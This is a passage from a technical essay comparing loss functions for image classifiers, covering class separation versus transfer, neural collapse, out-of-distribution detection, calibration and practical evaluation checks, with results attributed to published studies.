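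Across the different losses, the rank correlation between class separation and transfer was −0.93. The losses differ in many ways, so varying a single setting is a better test. Kornblith and colleagues varied the temperature of cosine softmax. As an illustration, the last column of the table gives how far the cosine with the correct class must exceed the cosine with each wrong class for an example to reach a margin of 5, assuming the cosines with all the wrong classes are equal and the class biases are zero.

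| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Probe, car models | Cosine lead at a margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 38.6% | 0.60 |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 0.95 |

At a temperature of 0.01, an example saturates once its activations are only slightly closer to the correct class's direction than to the others. Its gradient then almost vanishes, so its activations can keep most of what distinguishes it from other examples in its class. At 0.08, the activations must point almost exactly in the class's direction before the example saturates. Early saturation, the suspected cause of gradient starvation, may therefore preserve information that isn't needed to predict the training labels.

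Consistent with this, class separation on the training set under softmax cross-entropy peaked at epoch 32 and then fell, while under every other objective it was highest at the last checkpoint.

### Predictive features and irrelevant ones

These results concern different information from the claim that restraining logits preserves features, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Pezeshki and colleagues designed the logit penalty to help a network learn additional features that predict the training label. Kornblith and colleagues mostly probed for information that the training label doesn't require, such as the model of a car. A penalty could make a network rely on ears as well as brightness to recognise cats, but also discard the colour of their fur.

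A secondary feature that every cat has can survive even if all cats end up with the same activations, because it helps distinguish cats from dogs. A feature that only one cat in ten has is more likely to be lost, because it also distinguishes cats from one another. Squared loss removed such a feature in the earlier rare-feature example.

Examples of the same class can have equal logits but different activations. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so activations can vary in more than 1,000 directions without changing any logit. Weight decay tends to remove this variation, so how much information is lost depends on regularisation and training time as well as the loss function.

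Kornblith and colleagues also tested the networks on altered versions of ImageNet with the same kinds of object, including drawings and corrupted photographs. The alternative losses did slightly better than softmax cross-entropy in almost all cases. On sketches, accuracy ranged only from 21.8% to 24.8% across all nine objectives. A poor probe result on new classes therefore doesn't imply poor robustness on the original ones. Because the experiments didn't include a planted shortcut, they can't show whether the alternative losses led networks to use more predictive features.

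### When different losses give the same features

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that the choice of loss stops mattering if the network is large enough and trains for long enough. Their argument rests on neural collapse, a pattern researchers often see late in training. All the examples in a class produce the same activations in the last hidden layer, and the class averages end up equally far apart. With three classes, the averages are 120 degrees apart, measured from their common centre. Each class's weights in the output layer point in the same direction as its average.

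Zhou and colleagues prove that this arrangement is the only global optimum, up to rotation and scale, for cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss (a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence). Earlier work covered squared loss. The theorem's main assumptions are equal class sizes, more hidden units than classes, weight decay, and hidden activations that training can set freely for each example.

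Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction with wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. After 800 epochs, the widest networks had nearly the same test accuracy under all four losses, but differences remained in some narrower networks and shorter runs. They conclude that one loss does better than another when training stops short of the optimum.

This is compatible with the ImageNet results, because those networks were still far from collapse. Their training accuracy was 93.6% with softmax cross-entropy and 91.7% with squared loss. A standard measure of variation within classes, which reaches zero at full collapse, was 21.2 for softmax cross-entropy and 2.7 for the logit penalty. Cross-entropy networks trained until they collapsed would presumably lose their advantage in transfer.

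Zhou and colleagues leave transfer and robustness to future work. Their theorem, like Guo et al.'s analysis of label smoothing, leaves out the network's inputs, so it can't distinguish a network that recognises cats by brightness from one that recognises them by their ears. The assumption that classes are equal in size also fails on Waterbirds, where more than three-quarters of the training pictures are landbirds.

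*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) points out that collapse on the training set doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data either. It proves that collapse and vanishing test error can occur together when the classes satisfy a linear separability condition.

### More recent comparisons

Recent evidence supports Kornblith and colleagues' finding about squared loss. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. Cross-entropy beat squared loss by 17.7 points when they trained probes on the new datasets, and by 6.7 points at detecting images from an unfamiliar dataset.

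Harun and colleagues also compared the layers of a VGG17 network and found that layers with more tightly clustered classes were better at detecting unfamiliar pictures but worse for transfer. Masarczyk and colleagues found a similar trade-off at high temperature.

Their remedy uses different layers for the two jobs. They add a loss term that pushes neighbouring activations apart in the main network, then attach two extra layers with fixed weights that encourage tight classes. In the VGG17, probes had an error rate of 41.9% on the main network's features and 66.4% on those from the extra layers, compared with 49.5% for an ordinary VGG17. Group normalisation contributed a lot to this improvement. With batch normalisation, the new method's error rate was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's. For a small vision transformer, the method lowered the error rate by only 0.05 points.

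Total variation within classes may also be too crude a measure. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies networks trained without labels and considers variation only along the directions that separate the new task's classes. This agrees with the car example above, where a probe fails only if unrelated variation hides the direction it needs.

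### What to check after changing the loss

Average accuracy is the easiest measure to check and the least informative about neglected features. Well-tuned losses often differ by less than one percentage point, so each loss needs several runs. Each also needs its own stopping point. Kornblith and colleagues, for example, trained for 146 epochs with softmax cross-entropy and 196 with squared loss.

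None of these large comparisons reports worst-group accuracy, so it has to be measured separately. As with the logit penalty, the cross-entropy baseline needs a tuned decision threshold. If worst-group accuracy improves while the accuracy of a probe for the secondary feature stays the same, the new loss has probably changed how the last layer uses the feature.

Transfer matters if anyone will reuse the hidden features. The probe dataset should have classes that the training set lacks, because overlapping classes can make tightly clustered features look more transferable than they are. An earlier block is worth probing as well as the last hidden layer, with the probe's regularisation tuned separately for each network. If users will fine-tune the whole network, the test should include full fine-tuning too.

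Calibration can get worse even when a loss restrains the logits. Kornblith and colleagues measured expected calibration error before and after dividing the logits by a temperature fitted on held-out data. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Loss | Calibration error | After fitting a temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.073 | 0.027 |
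| Label smoothing | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Logit penalty | 0.090 | 0.055 |

The logit penalty had the worst calibration of the eight objectives tested, both before and after this correction, possibly because the penalty was weak. With 1,000 classes, the coefficients searched imply a target confidence between 98.3% and 99.9% on training examples, while accuracy on new images was only 77.7%.

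They report no calibration results for networks trained with squared loss, whose outputs are not probabilities. Applying a softmax to these outputs can give misleading confidences. An example that fits its targets exactly would get 23% confidence with ten classes and targets of 0 and 1, but practically 100% with 1,000 classes and a correct-class target of 30. Anyone who needs probabilities from these networks should fit the conversion on validation data, then check it separately on examples where the features conflict.

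The learning rate needs retuning because each loss produces gradients of a different size. Hui and Belkin say that squared loss needs a higher learning rate than cross-entropy, but their listed settings don't always follow that pattern. The rate was 2.5 times higher for BERT on sentence matching, unchanged for many other tasks, and ten times lower for enwik8. A sensible test uses at least three learning rates for each loss and reports average and worst-group accuracy at each rate. If the new loss does better only at the learning rate chosen for cross-entropy, cross-entropy may just need retuning.
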